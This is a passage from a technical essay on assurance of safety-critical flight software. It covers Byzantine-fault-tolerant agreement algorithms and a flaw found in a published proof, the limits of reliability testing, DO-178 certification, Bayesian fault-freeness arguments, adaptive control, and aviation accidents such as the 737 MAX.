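Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, had already posed and solved the problem without the analogy of the generals. In a later note on the 1980 paper, Lamport says people often credit him unfairly with inventing the problem. The SIFT team had formulated it before he came to SRI, and Shostak found the solution for four computers and proved the general impossibility result.

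A solution must meet two conditions when one computer, the transmitter, sends a value to the rest:

1. Agreement: all good receivers settle on the same value.
2. Validity: if the transmitter is good, that value is the one it sent.

Three computers cannot guarantee both agreement and validity if one of them may be faulty. Let A be the transmitter, and let B and C report to each other what they received. Suppose B receives 4 from A, while C reports that A sent 9. If A is good and C is faulty, validity requires B to choose 4. But A may instead be faulty and have sent 9 to C. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must choose 4 in both. By the same reasoning, if C receives 9 from A and a report of 4 from B, it must choose 9. So when A is faulty, B and C are both good but disagree. Further messages don't help, because a faulty computer can always make the two cases look the same.

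A fourth computer breaks the tie. The algorithm, called Oral Messages, needs one round of relaying to tolerate one fault:

1. A sends its value to B, C and D.
2. Each of these relays the value it received to the other two.
3. Each now has three values, one from A and two relayed. It takes the majority, or a default fixed beforehand if there is no majority.

| Faulty computer | What it does | B's values | C's values | D's values | Choice of the good receivers |
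|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | A sends 4; D relays 7 to B and 12 to C | 4, 4, 7 | 4, 4, 12 | (faulty) | 4 |
| A | Sends 4 to B, 4 to C, 9 to D | 4, 4, 9 | 4, 4, 9 | 4, 4, 9 | 4 |
| A | Sends 4 to B, 5 to C, 9 to D | 4, 5, 9 | 4, 5, 9 | 4, 5, 9 | the default |

When a sensor is faulty, the good computers may agree on a useless value for its reading. That is tolerable if other sensors measure the same quantity, because every good computer then selects from the same set of readings and calculates the same output.

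To tolerate f faults, designers need at least 3f + 1 computers. If 3f were enough, three computers could tolerate one fault by each simulating f computers, which the argument above rules out. The algorithm also needs f + 1 rounds of messages, counting the original transmission. For one fault, each value takes 9 messages, so a full exchange, in which each of the four computers transmits a value, takes 36. For two faults, a full exchange among seven computers takes 1,092 messages. RVS, a computer-safety group in Bielefeld, suggests that these requirements partly explain why practitioners were slow to take Byzantine faults seriously.

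Digital signatures reduce the required number of computers to 2f + 1, according to Lamport's note. In the three-computer example, C could no longer claim that A had sent 9 unless it held a 9 signed by A. But designers must then assume that a faulty computer cannot forge a signature, which is a restriction on its behaviour.

In *Logic and Epistemology in Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2013) offers the trade as a model for resilience in general and says that Byzantine faults carry "no epistemic doubt" because they are completely unspecified. That is true of how a faulty computer behaves, but the algorithm still assumes that messages between good computers arrive correctly, that a receiver knows who sent each message and can detect a missing one, and that there are no more than f faults at a time. A lightning strike or a shared software bug that disables two of four computers defeats the algorithm,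 even if it assumes nothing about how each one fails.

### Assumption coverage

Is the weaker assumption worth the extra computers? In 1992 David Powell, of the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, proposed a way to decide, and Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, restated the main results. He defines the coverage of an assumption as the probability that it is true of the real system. For an assumption about failures, this is the probability that a fault, when it occurs, behaves as the designers assumed. If X is the assumption, then

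$$P(\text{system works}) = P(\text{system works} \mid X)\,P(X) + \varepsilon$$

where ε is the usually small probability that the system works even though X is false. Apart from ε, a system can be no more dependable than its assumptions are likely to be true. The epistemic doubt about X is 1 − P(X). A flaw in the design or its proof lowers the other factor, P(system works | X), and so do random faults that exceed the number the design can tolerate.

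Weakening an assumption can never reduce its coverage. The assumption that computers never fail has almost no coverage. The assumption that they fail only by crashing, or falling silent, has more, and an assumption that allows any behaviour has complete coverage. But weaker assumptions also require more computers. If faulty computers only crash, k + 1 computers are enough to tolerate k faults, because one survivor can keep the system running. If faulty computers can do anything, the system needs 3k + 1, and each additional computer is another that can fail.

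Powell compared the two for computers that each fail once in five years on average, on a mission of ten hours. Each then has about a 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ chance of failing during the mission. Let c be the coverage of the crash assumption. In his model, a single fault that is not a crash brings down the designs that assume crashes. Keeping only the largest terms, the probabilities of failure are:

| Faults tolerated | Crash-only design | Byzantine-tolerant design | Share of non-crash faults at which the two are equal |
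|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 computers: 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ + 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ (1 − c) | 4 computers: 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1 in 1,750 |
| 2 | 3 computers: 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ + 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ (1 − c) | 7 computers: 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 1 in 1.7 million |

With perfect coverage, the pair is one-sixth as likely to fail as the four Byzantine-tolerant computers. Powell therefore concludes that more permissive assumptions have higher coverage but do "not necessarily" give higher dependability. The last column matters more for aircraft. Engineers might be able to show that fewer than one fault in 1,750 departs from the crash assumption, but they would have great difficulty showing that fewer than one in 1.7 million does. The case for the more permissive assumption therefore gets stronger as the safety target gets stricter.

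Adding computers can make a system less reliable when the fault assumption is poor. At 99.9% coverage, a system of three computers assumed to fail only by crashing fails more often than a system of two, because the third computer adds another chance of a fault the design cannot handle.

Designers can also raise the coverage of the crash assumption by building hardware that shuts itself down. In a self-checking pair, two controllers do the same calculation, and a checker passes on the result only if they agree. Rushby used a model checker, a program that searches every behaviour a model allows, to find the assumptions such a pair depends on, and found four. Two fail only if two parts break at once. A design change removed the third, which concerned healthy controllers that receive different inputs but happen to calculate the same output. The fourth is that when both controllers receive the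 same input, it is correct. A single fault in the part that distributes the data can violate this assumption, so engineers should focus their effort there.

In the late 1990s Powell worked on GUARDS, a design for railways, spacecraft and nuclear propulsion that let its users choose their fault assumptions. They could use four computers with no assumptions about faults, three with authenticated messages, or two self-checking computers assumed to fail only by crashing.

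### An illustration with three and four computers

The comparison is simpler for three voting computers, which already tolerate a wrong output from one of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each computer fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴ per mission, and that a fault is Byzantine with probability u = 10⁻³. Suppose also, pessimistically, that every Byzantine fault defeats the vote.

The three voters fail if any two computers fail, or if one has a Byzantine fault:

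$$3p^2 + 3pu = 3\times10^{-8} + 3\times10^{-7} = 3.3\times10^{-7}$$

Four computers running the Oral Messages algorithm can mask any single fault, so they fail only if two computers do. There are six possible pairs:

$$6p^2 = 6\times10^{-8}$$

The three voters are more than five times as likely to fail as the four computers. The four computers are more reliable whenever u is greater than p. A fourth computer adds three pairs that might fail together, which raises the probability of system failure by 3p², but it prevents single Byzantine faults from causing a failure, which lowers the probability by 3pu. If only one fault in 100,000 were Byzantine, the three voters would fail about half as often as the four computers. More reliable hardware favours the weaker fault assumption, because a smaller p reduces double failures proportionally more than single Byzantine faults.

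The calculation assumes that the algorithm is correct. The more complex design's probability of failure is lower by 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, so if design flaws in its algorithm add more than that, the simpler design is safer. The fourth computer and the exchange of messages reduce epistemic doubt by removing 3 × 10⁻⁷ of risk from a false assumption about faults, but they add logic doubt because the more complex algorithm may contain a mistake.

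How sure the designers must be that the algorithm is correct depends on what would trigger a flaw in it. Suppose the algorithm might contain a mistake that brings down the system whenever any one computer fails, which happens on about 4 in 10,000 missions. The designers would have to be at least 99.93% sure that it contained no such mistake. Testing would immediately reveal a mistake that showed up on every mission, so the dangerous flaws are those that appear only under combinations of faults too rare to occur in testing.

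### Byzantine faults in real systems

The value of u depends on the hardware, and the known cases show at least that it is not zero. NASA's *Test Stories*, a web page edited by Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell in 2012, describes a case on the Space Shuttle. At 12:12 GMT on 13 May 2008, technicians were loading fuel for mission STS-124 when one of the orbiter's four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the rest, and the countdown had to stop. During troubleshooting the remaining two also began to disagree, so that no two computers agreed.

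All four computers were working correctly, but a diode had cracked in a unit that passed data to them. As the crack opened, the diode began to act as a capacitor and shrank some of the pulses on the data bus. Whether a receiver registered a weak pulse depended on its sensitivity, which varied with manufacture, temperature and supply voltage. The least sensitive receiver lost the pulses first. A signal near the threshold between 0 and 1 and slight differences between receivers are therefore enough to cause a Byzantine fault, even when no component is malicious.

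About twenty years earlier, a technician had fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a Shuttle data bus in a laboratory. Signals reflected off them and formed a standing wave, and the computers split two against two. On both occasions the Shuttle had the four computers needed to tolerate a Byzantine fault, but according to NASA, its fault-handling software was not correctly designed to do so.

Experimenters have also produced Byzantine faults deliberately, by bombarding a controller chip for TTP/C, a data bus for cars and aircraft, with heavy ions. In many thousands of runs, they recorded several system failures due to these faults. Most came from messages sent slightly too early or too late. Chips with fast clocks accepted an early message that chips with slow clocks rejected, and the bus's membership rules then stopped the two groups from communicating. TTP/C's clock algorithm would have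 tolerated the bad timing, but it depended on the membership service, which would not have. Later chips included parity checks and other protection.

Computers can disagree even when no part is broken. Many flight systems take the middle one of three sensor values and ignore any value too far from it. Suppose the limit is 10, two sensors read 91 and 109, and the third varies around 100. A computer that samples the third at 102 rejects the 91, and another that samples it a moment later at 98 rejects the 109. From then on, the two computers use different sensors. Designers had added the rejection rule so that the system could survive a second sensor failure, but the rule also created this new source of disagreement.

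Commercial aircraft have had similar trouble. A series of incidents in the digital flight controls of a major airliner type almost led to its grounding, according to RVS's summary of a 2003 paper by Driscoll and three colleagues. In *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Driscoll (2021) discusses a later incident on an Airbus A330 and says it was not the first Byzantine failure among those components. He complains that the recommended fixes reduced the chance of a recurrence by some unmeasurable amount and left the underlying problem in place.

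None of these cases gives a value for u, because nobody reports how many ordinary faults occurred for each Byzantine one. The TTP/C runs come closest, with several failures in many thousands of runs, which might suggest a figure of around one in a thousand. But the experimenters tested one early chip under radiation and counted only faults that brought down the system, so the figure is a poor guide to other hardware. Engineers who don't recognise a Byzantine fault will also record it as something else. In the illustration, the fourth computer is worth adding if u is above one in ten thousand. The incidents make that plausible, and a designer who wanted to rely on three simple voters would have to show that u was lower.

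### A published proof that missed a case

The remaining question is how likely the algorithm is to be wrong. Oral Messages had a standard proof, which researchers had checked by machine. But the algorithm wastes hardware because it treats every fault as the worst kind, although most real faults are much easier to handle. As a result, five or six computers tolerate no more faults than four.

In 1988 Thambidurai and Park proposed a hybrid model with three classes of fault. In Lincoln and Rushby's terms, a manifest fault produces a missing or obviously corrupt value that every good receiver recognises as bad. A symmetric fault delivers the same wrong value to every receiver. All other faults are arbitrary, or Byzantine. Because this last class has no restrictions, the three classes cover every possible fault, and designers can take advantage of the easier classes without assuming that any kind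 of fault won't occur.

Thambidurai and Park's Algorithm Z changed Oral Messages in one respect. A receiver that got an obviously bad value recorded it as E, for error, and relayed E. When the receivers voted, they discarded every E. Thambidurai and Park published a proof of correctness.

Lincoln and Rushby found the mistake while checking that proof with PVS. The proof omitted the case where a good computer has to relay an E. Suppose there are five computers, of which A has crashed, B, C and D are good, and X is Byzantine. Algorithm Z was supposed to handle this. B, C and D each record and relay E, while X sends 1 to B, 2 to C and 3 to D. Each good receiver discards its E's, which leaves only the value from X, so B, C and D settle on 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Adding more computers does not help, because the vote discards every correct report that A has failed.

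Lincoln and Rushby also had difficulty repairing the algorithm. They first tried adding a second value, RE, for a reported error, which receivers would keep in the vote. With four computers and a Byzantine transmitter, this fails if the transmitter sends E to one receiver, RE to another and an ordinary value to the third. The first receiver discards its own E, but the others count its report as RE, so the receivers vote on different sets. Lincoln and Rushby tried further repairs and wrote convincing informal proofs of these too, but found that they were also wrong.

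The version that survived, OMH, records how many times computers have passed an error on. A receiver that gets E relays R(E), meaning "I report an error", and the next would relay R(R(E)). Receivers discard only a plain E from another receiver, which shows that the other receiver has failed. After the vote, each removes one R from the result. In the five-computer case, B, C and D each have three copies of R(E) and one stray value from X. They choose R(E), remove the R, and correctly conclude that A has failed.

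The main step of the proof is a count. Let n be the number of computers, and suppose that a of the receivers are Byzantine, s are symmetric-faulty and c are manifest-faulty. If the transmitter is not Byzantine, at least n − 1 − (a + s + c) good receivers report the same thing. Each good receiver discards c errors, so at most n − 1 − c votes remain, and the good reports have a majority if

$$2\,(n-1-a-s-c) > n-1-c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n > 2(a+s)+c+1$$

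An induction on m, the number of relaying rounds, extends this to the general condition n > 2(a + s) + c + m, where m is at least the number of Byzantine faults. PVS checked every step, including the cases the informal proofs had skipped.

Under the usual analysis, Oral Messages with six computers and one round of relaying is guaranteed to mask only one fault. In the same configuration, OMH can mask one Byzantine and two manifest faults, or five manifest faults. Part of the improvement comes from better analysis, since Lincoln and Rushby showed that Oral Messages also tolerates more than its designers had claimed. In the illustration above, if nine faults in ten were manifest, four computers running OMH would survive most double failures, and the system's probability of failure would fall from 6 × 10⁻⁸ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

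With the illustrative numbers, the combination of a crash and a Byzantine fault that exposes the flaw in Algorithm Z would occur among five computers with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mission, far below the 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ that the more complex design could tolerate. But engineers could calculate this only after someone found the flaw, which a published proof had not revealed. An error in such an algorithm is a single point of failure for every system that uses it. Lincoln and Rushby add that the algorithm in MAFT, the flight computer for which engineers first developed hybrid fault models, apparently did not have the flaw.

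A machine-checked proof leaves some logic doubt in place because it covers only the algorithm, which programmers still have to turn into code that runs on time on real processors. For the algorithm itself, the proof removed the kind of error that had just misled two pairs of specialists. In *Formal Verification of an Interactive Consistency Algorithm for the Draper FTP Architecture*, Lincoln and Rushby (1994) verified an algorithm for a different flight computer, whose parts were not all alike. They argued that engineers could reuse specifications and proofs from earlier work, and that such verification had become very economical.

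## 1982 to 2011: certification rules that favour fixed designs

A verified voting algorithm keeps an aircraft flying when one of its computers breaks. It does not protect against a bug in the program that all the computers run, because healthy computers running it agree on the same wrong answer. An authority that certifies an airliner therefore has to judge the software itself. Between 1982 and 2011 the aviation industry settled on a way of doing this that suits designs whose behaviour engineers can fully specify in advance.

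### A target that testing cannot reach

The US regulation on aircraft systems, section 25.1309, is less than a page long and does not mention software. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) fills in the detail. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) explains that a failure counts as catastrophic if it could prevent continued safe flight and landing. No such failure should occur in the life of an aircraft type, a requirement that engineers usually express as a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

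The figure looks less extreme when applied to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life. If each flies about nine hours a day, the fleet accumulates 10⁸ hours, so a system that just meets the target has about a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe in the fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems.

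Engineers cannot feasibly measure very low failure rates by running the software and counting its failures. A system that fails once in 10⁹ hours takes, on average, about 114,000 years to produce its first failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) sets a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight, and arrives at the same 114,000 years with ten copies running at once. With 10,000 copies the test would still last 114 years, and a single failure is too little data for a good estimate.

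A test without failures proves surprisingly little. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer,

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight, which is far too low for an airliner. To have a 50% chance of running another 10⁹ hours without failure, it must already have run 10⁹ hours without one. An observer with strong reasons to trust the program could be more confident, but very little of that confidence would come from the test.

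Engineers who fix each bug as it appears can extrapolate from the improvement to estimate how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its developers removed six bugs. On the fitted curve, the program would meet the target after the developers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

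Faster testing helps some systems. If a program receives one input a day in service and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes only 1.3 years. But flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate saves no time. Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. This reduces the statistical uncertainty, but the tests are still limited by epistemic doubt about whether the simulated inputs resemble real ones and whether the tester can recognise a wrong output.

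Designers also cannot get round the problem by having separate teams write several versions of the program and deciding the output by a vote among the versions. In experiments, independently written versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers could not multiply the versions' failure probabilities.

### What the guidelines require instead

Until the late 1970s, authorities treated aircraft software as an accessory to mechanical and analogue equipment and assessed it the same way, by statistical testing. But by then programs were becoming complex enough for design errors to matter. In 1982 RTCA, an industry body that advises the FAA, published DO-178, which described best practice for showing that software is safe. DO-178A followed in 1985, DO-178B in the early 1990s and DO-178C in 2011.

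The two later versions set five levels according to the worst that a software failure could do. At each level, the developer must meet a number of "objectives". These totals come from Rushby's reports and slides:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target for the failure, per hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | 71 |
| B | Severe | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | 69 |
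| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 28 | 26 |
| E | None | none | none | none |

The objectives concern the developer's work. Requirements must be accurate, consistent and detailed enough to check. Developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and all code back to a requirement. Testers must measure how much of the program their tests exercise. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. At the higher levels, people other than the developers must do more of the checking.

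None of this measures a failure rate. Going from Level B to Level A adds two objectives and requires more independence, while the target failure rate becomes a hundred times stricter. Rushby calls the relation between the objectives and the target a conundrum. Littlewood and Strigini had earlier paraphrased DO-178B more harshly: a very low failure probability is necessary, nobody can prove it, so the authority will accept some other, insufficient method. They admit that some people called this a caricature. Others concluded from the same mathematics that DO-178B was right not to demand a proof nobody could give.

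*Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics and electrical systems at the British Civil Aviation Authority, as admitting that there were limits to what the authority could verify about the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini offered a better reading of the objectives. Reviews, tracing and proof are meant to find and remove faults, so they are evidence that the software may have none. They give little evidence of how often the software fails if it does have a fault. This reading leads naturally to a preference for static designs, because a reviewer looking for every fault needs a finished system to examine, and simple designs that change little from their predecessors are the easiest to examine thoroughly.

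### Requirements that are incomplete on purpose

Rushby's *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009) explains why adaptive controllers did not fit the certification rules. Authorities certify a final configuration that will not change in service, and DO-178B relies on developers to specify the expected behaviour completely and verify it. An adaptive controller learns some of its behaviour in flight, and Rushby concludes that its designers have "no clear means of complying".

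This applies more to the system than to the code. The update rule k′ = gex from the one-parameter controller is a complete requirement for a programmer, who could trace it to a few lines of code and test them as thoroughly as any others. The developer might well meet the objectives for those lines, yet nobody would know which gains the rule would produce over the next ten years, or whether the aircraft would be safe with all of them. DO-178B leaves that question to the system engineers, who must supply safe requirements before software assurance begins.

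Section 12.3 of DO-178B does let a developer use an alternative method, with a rationale showing that it satisfies the system's safety objectives. Rushby points out that this is awkward because DO-178B gives no explicit rationale for its own methods, so the developer has nothing to compare with. DO-178C adds that an assurance case is one way to present the rationale.

The FAA does not appear to have gone further and prohibited adaptive control. Rushby wrote on a 2013 slide that the "FAA disallows adaptive control due to logic doubt", but he cited no regulation there, and his longer accounts describe something milder. In his 2009 paper, he says only that the standards "do not have provisions" for behaviour that engineers cannot predict at certification. Manufacturers propose their own means of compliance, and DO-178B is the usual choice but not compulsory. The FAA can also write special conditions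 for a novel feature, as it did for the data networks of the Boeing 787. In 2016 it published research by Wilkinson and colleagues on how to verify adaptive systems, which suggests that it had not banned them.

"Lacked provisions" is the better description, and "disallows" seems to be a slide's shorthand for the practical result, which may have been close to a ban. A manufacturer would have had to develop a new safety argument at its own expense without knowing whether the authority would accept it, whereas a gain schedule had an established route to approval.

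IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, addresses self-changing software more directly. It grades systems by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to the most demanding, SIL 4. Part 3 of the 2010 edition lists two relevant techniques for software architecture. Dynamic reconfiguration reassigns a system's tasks to the remaining hardware after a fault, and "artificial intelligence fault correction" uses AI methods to work out a response to a fault. The standard makes no recommendation for or against either technique at SIL 1, and marks both "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer may still use them at those levels after justifying the choice and agreeing it with the assessor. Neither entry covers adjusting controller gains, but a developer proposing that could expect the same suspicion.

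IEC 61508, like DO-178B, has trouble with numerical reliability claims. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that Part 3 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, while Part 7 acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of the standard still could not agree what reliability a developer may claim for following its recommended practices.

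### What a clean service record adds

If the objectives are evidence that software has no faults, the survival formula that Rushby borrows from Strigini and Povyakalo shows how they might justify certification. With q for the confidence that the software has no fault, and f for its chance of failing on a given flight if it has one, the formula is

$$P = q + (1-q)(1-f)^n$$

Since P is never less than q, thorough checking can support a claim about 10⁸ flights that no test could. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, expect that the public would also want some protection in case the software is faulty. If q is 90%, there is still a 10% chance that the software has a fault, and that fault might cause a failure on one flight in a hundred.

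Experience in service provides that protection. Suppose that q is 90% and that any fault would cause a failure on one flight in 10,000, so f = 10⁻⁴. After r flights without failure, Bayes' rule raises the confidence that there is no fault to

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)(1-f)^r}$$

| Failure-free flights so far | Confidence that there is no fault | Chance of surviving the next 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
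| 0 | 90% | 93.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 94.2% |
| 10,000 | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Nobody knows f in practice, and its value greatly affects the result. If the fault appears on only one flight in ten million, 100,000 clean flights raise the confidence from 90% to only 90.1%. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore use the value of f that gives the most pessimistic forecast. A frequent fault would already have appeared and a very rare one will probably stay hidden, so the worst case lies between them. When the forecast covers as many flights as the record, the worst case is a fault that had about an even chance of appearing already. With q at 90%, the software then has at least a 97.4% chance of getting through the next period without failure. This minimum drops to 92.9% if the next period is nine times as long as the record, and to 90%, the same as q, if the period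 is unlimited.

Rushby, in *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, uses this to reconstruct how certification works. The steps are:

1. Assurance gives high confidence that the software has no fault, say 90%.
2. Flight tests provide perhaps 1,000 failure-free flights. That is far too few to forecast 10⁸, but only a handful of aircraft enter service at first, and the authority needs a forecast for their first six months.
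3. Those months add to the record, which supports a forecast for a larger fleet over the next six.
4. The process repeats. If something goes wrong, the authority can ground the fleet while engineers fix it.

If the record doubles at each step, it grows from 1,000 flights to more than 10⁸ in 17 steps. Each step has a guarantee of at least 97.4%, given that the earlier steps went well. But when the aircraft type enters service, the forecast for its whole life is still little better than 90%.

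Rushby calls this the first scientific explanation of software certification in industries such as commercial aviation. The explanation fits what certification authorities do, but they do not calculate q, and an explanation worked out afterwards can fit a practice without being the reason it succeeds. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed testing the theory by experiment.

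The weakest number is q. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next project an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. By that rule, a 90% chance requires eight fault-free products in a row. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that nobody can know a past product was fault-free, only that it ran for a long time without trouble, and suggest treating such products as having a failure probability close to zero.

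The table also assumes that flights are independent samples of the same conditions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that when the assessor doubts this assumption, confidence in a very low failure probability may rise at first with failure-free testing and then fall towards zero. This can happen because a long run of successes may mean only that the tests resemble one another.

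A single failure proves that there was a fault, so q drops to zero and the guarantee disappears. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to records with some failures, but the guaranteed chance of survival still tends to zero as the forecast lengthens. Fixing the fault creates what Strigini and Povyakalo call "a new product and a new prior".

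### When the software changes itself

Strigini and Povyakalo do not discuss adaptive controllers, but if a repair by engineers creates a new product, so might a change the controller makes to itself. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a bad fix can increase the failure rate without limit, so a record from before the fix cannot rule out disaster after it. People review a fix before it flies, but they may not review a change the controller makes to itself before it takes effect.

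If 1,000 aircraft running the same static software have each made 1,000 failure-free flights, the manufacturer has a record of a million flights for one design, and with f = 10⁻⁴ the confidence that it has no fault is practically complete. If each controller has instead adapted to its own aircraft's wear and history, so far that nothing learned from one applies to another, each has a record of only 1,000 flights, and the confidence is 90.9%. Real adaptive controllers fall between these extremes. Most of the fleet's record still applies to a controller whose gains stay in a narrow range and return to similar values in similar conditions, but less of it applies to one that goes on learning.

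Time causes a further difficulty. In the survival formula, software that has no fault today has none in thirty years. Suppose instead that a controller starts without faults but has a probability h, on each flight, of adapting itself into an unsafe state. The probability that it starts safe and stays safe for n flights is

$$q\,(1-h)^n$$

The term that used to stay constant now decays. Over 10⁸ flights, with q at 90%, it falls to 81% if h is 10⁻⁹ and to 33% if h is 10⁻⁸. The manufacturer would have to show that h was around one in a billion, which testing cannot demonstrate. Butler and Finelli similarly noted in a footnote that if the chance of failure varies with time, testers must estimate it separately for each moment of interest.

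If developers could prove that the update rule never reaches an unsafe state, h would be zero. Any doubt about the proof or its assumptions would then count against q, and service experience could accumulate as before. Such a proof can mislead if its assumptions are wrong. In the Rohrs counterexample, an actuator lag that the designers had left out was enough to make the gains drift. Developers can also freeze the controller before it enters service, as later rules for machine learning require, so that the service record covers a single design.

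Recent work on self-driving cars addresses part of the problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) says that software updates and retraining make the relevance of past evidence uncertain. Its method reuses old evidence conservatively, but assumes that the system stays fixed and only its surroundings change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes other methods, some of which let a safe record from before a change count as evidence afterwards if the assessor can argue that the change was an improvement. For a controller that adapts in flight, the assessor would have to make that argument in advance for every change the controller might make.

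### The faults that fixed designs keep

Rushby describes the drawback of this approach in claiming that software-related airliner incidents all began with flawed requirements, and none with a coding defect. The Boeing 737 MAX is the most serious case. Its MCAS function pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appeared too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018 a misaligned sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false reading, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

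Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the first crash, found that the designers' assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction were consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect. This supports Rushby's argument, because the flawed requirements depended on false assumptions about a sensor and people.

The same report also describes an error that may contradict Rushby's claim. The aircraft should have displayed an alert when its two sensors disagreed, but the display software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. Boeing acknowledged that the software did not meet Boeing's requirement. The investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing factor because an alert might have helped mechanics find the bad sensor after an earlier flight. The error is consistent with Rushby's claim if somebody made it while translating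 Boeing's requirement into requirements for the software, but the claim is false if a programmer made it while writing the code.

In October 2008 a Qantas A330 pitched down twice off Western Australia and injured more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that an air-data unit had sent brief spikes in its angle-of-attack readings. The flight computers ignored a spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but a second spike at the end of that interval got through. The designers had not foreseen this pattern, so the specified algorithm was flawed and relied on a false assumption about how a faulty unit behaves.

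The other case involved a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that pitched up sharply after leaving Perth in August 2005. A software error had allowed its inertial unit to use an accelerometer that the unit had recorded as faulty four years earlier. This seems to be an ordinary bug, though one could also call it a gap in the requirements, because the Bureau found that the test requirements had not included this combination of failures. But if every omitted case counts as a requirements fault, hardly any bug could refute Rushby's claim. The record supports the more modest claim that false assumptions caused the worst accidents and coding errors played a smaller part.

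Adaptive software would not necessarily have prevented the accidents. An adaptive controller that relied on the same single sensor would have adapted to its false reading. Boeing repaired MCAS by making it compare both sensors and disabling the function when they disagree. This replaces the assumption that one sensor is right with the weaker assumption that the two will not fail in the same way at the same time. The repaired software is slightly more complex than the original and just as static.

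Fixed designs also have a good record to weigh against these accidents. Rushby judged in 2013 that airliners had flown enough without a crash due to software to support a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, perhaps below 10⁻⁸. Those bounds are still ten to a hundred times higher than the target, and they exclude crashes caused by wrong requirements, which he does not count as software failures. But no adaptive flight control system had a comparable civil record.

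## 1989 to 2015: flight trials of adaptive control for damaged aircraft

On 19 July 1989 the fan disk in a DC-10's tail engine burst in flight, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The pilots of United Airlines Flight 232 could no longer move any control surface. The manufacturer had considered the loss of all three systems too unlikely to need a procedure, which was reasonable only if the systems would fail independently. The crew steered with the two remaining engines for about forty minutes and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

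More thrust on one side turns and banks an aircraft, and more thrust from both engines raises the nose if they are mounted under the wings. But engines take seconds to respond, and without its elevators an airliner swings slowly between climbing and descending, so a pilot who corrects each swing as it appears is usually too late.

NASA's engineers programmed a computer to work out the thrust for each engine from the flight path and heading the pilot selected. A NASA pilot landed an F-15 in April 1993 and an MD-11 airliner in August 1995 using only engine thrust for control. This was backup control more than adaptation, because the engineers had fixed the control rules beforehand and the computer learned nothing about the damage. The backup removed the need to assume that at least one hydraulic system would survive, and engineers could analyse it like any other static design.

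Adaptive controllers addressed a different problem, in which an aircraft's control surfaces still work but no longer have the effect its designers expected. They would not have helped Flight 232 unless they could also command the engines. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a failed actuator may make some motions uncontrollable, so that no control signal can produce them.

### A neural network in the control loop

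The X-36 was a remotely piloted, 28%-scale model of a tailless fighter. In December 1998 the US Air Force and Boeing tested RESTORE on it in two flights. RESTORE was a controller in which a neural network adjusted the commands after simulated control-surface failures. The flights showed that the approach was workable, but two flights of an unmanned model could not show much more.

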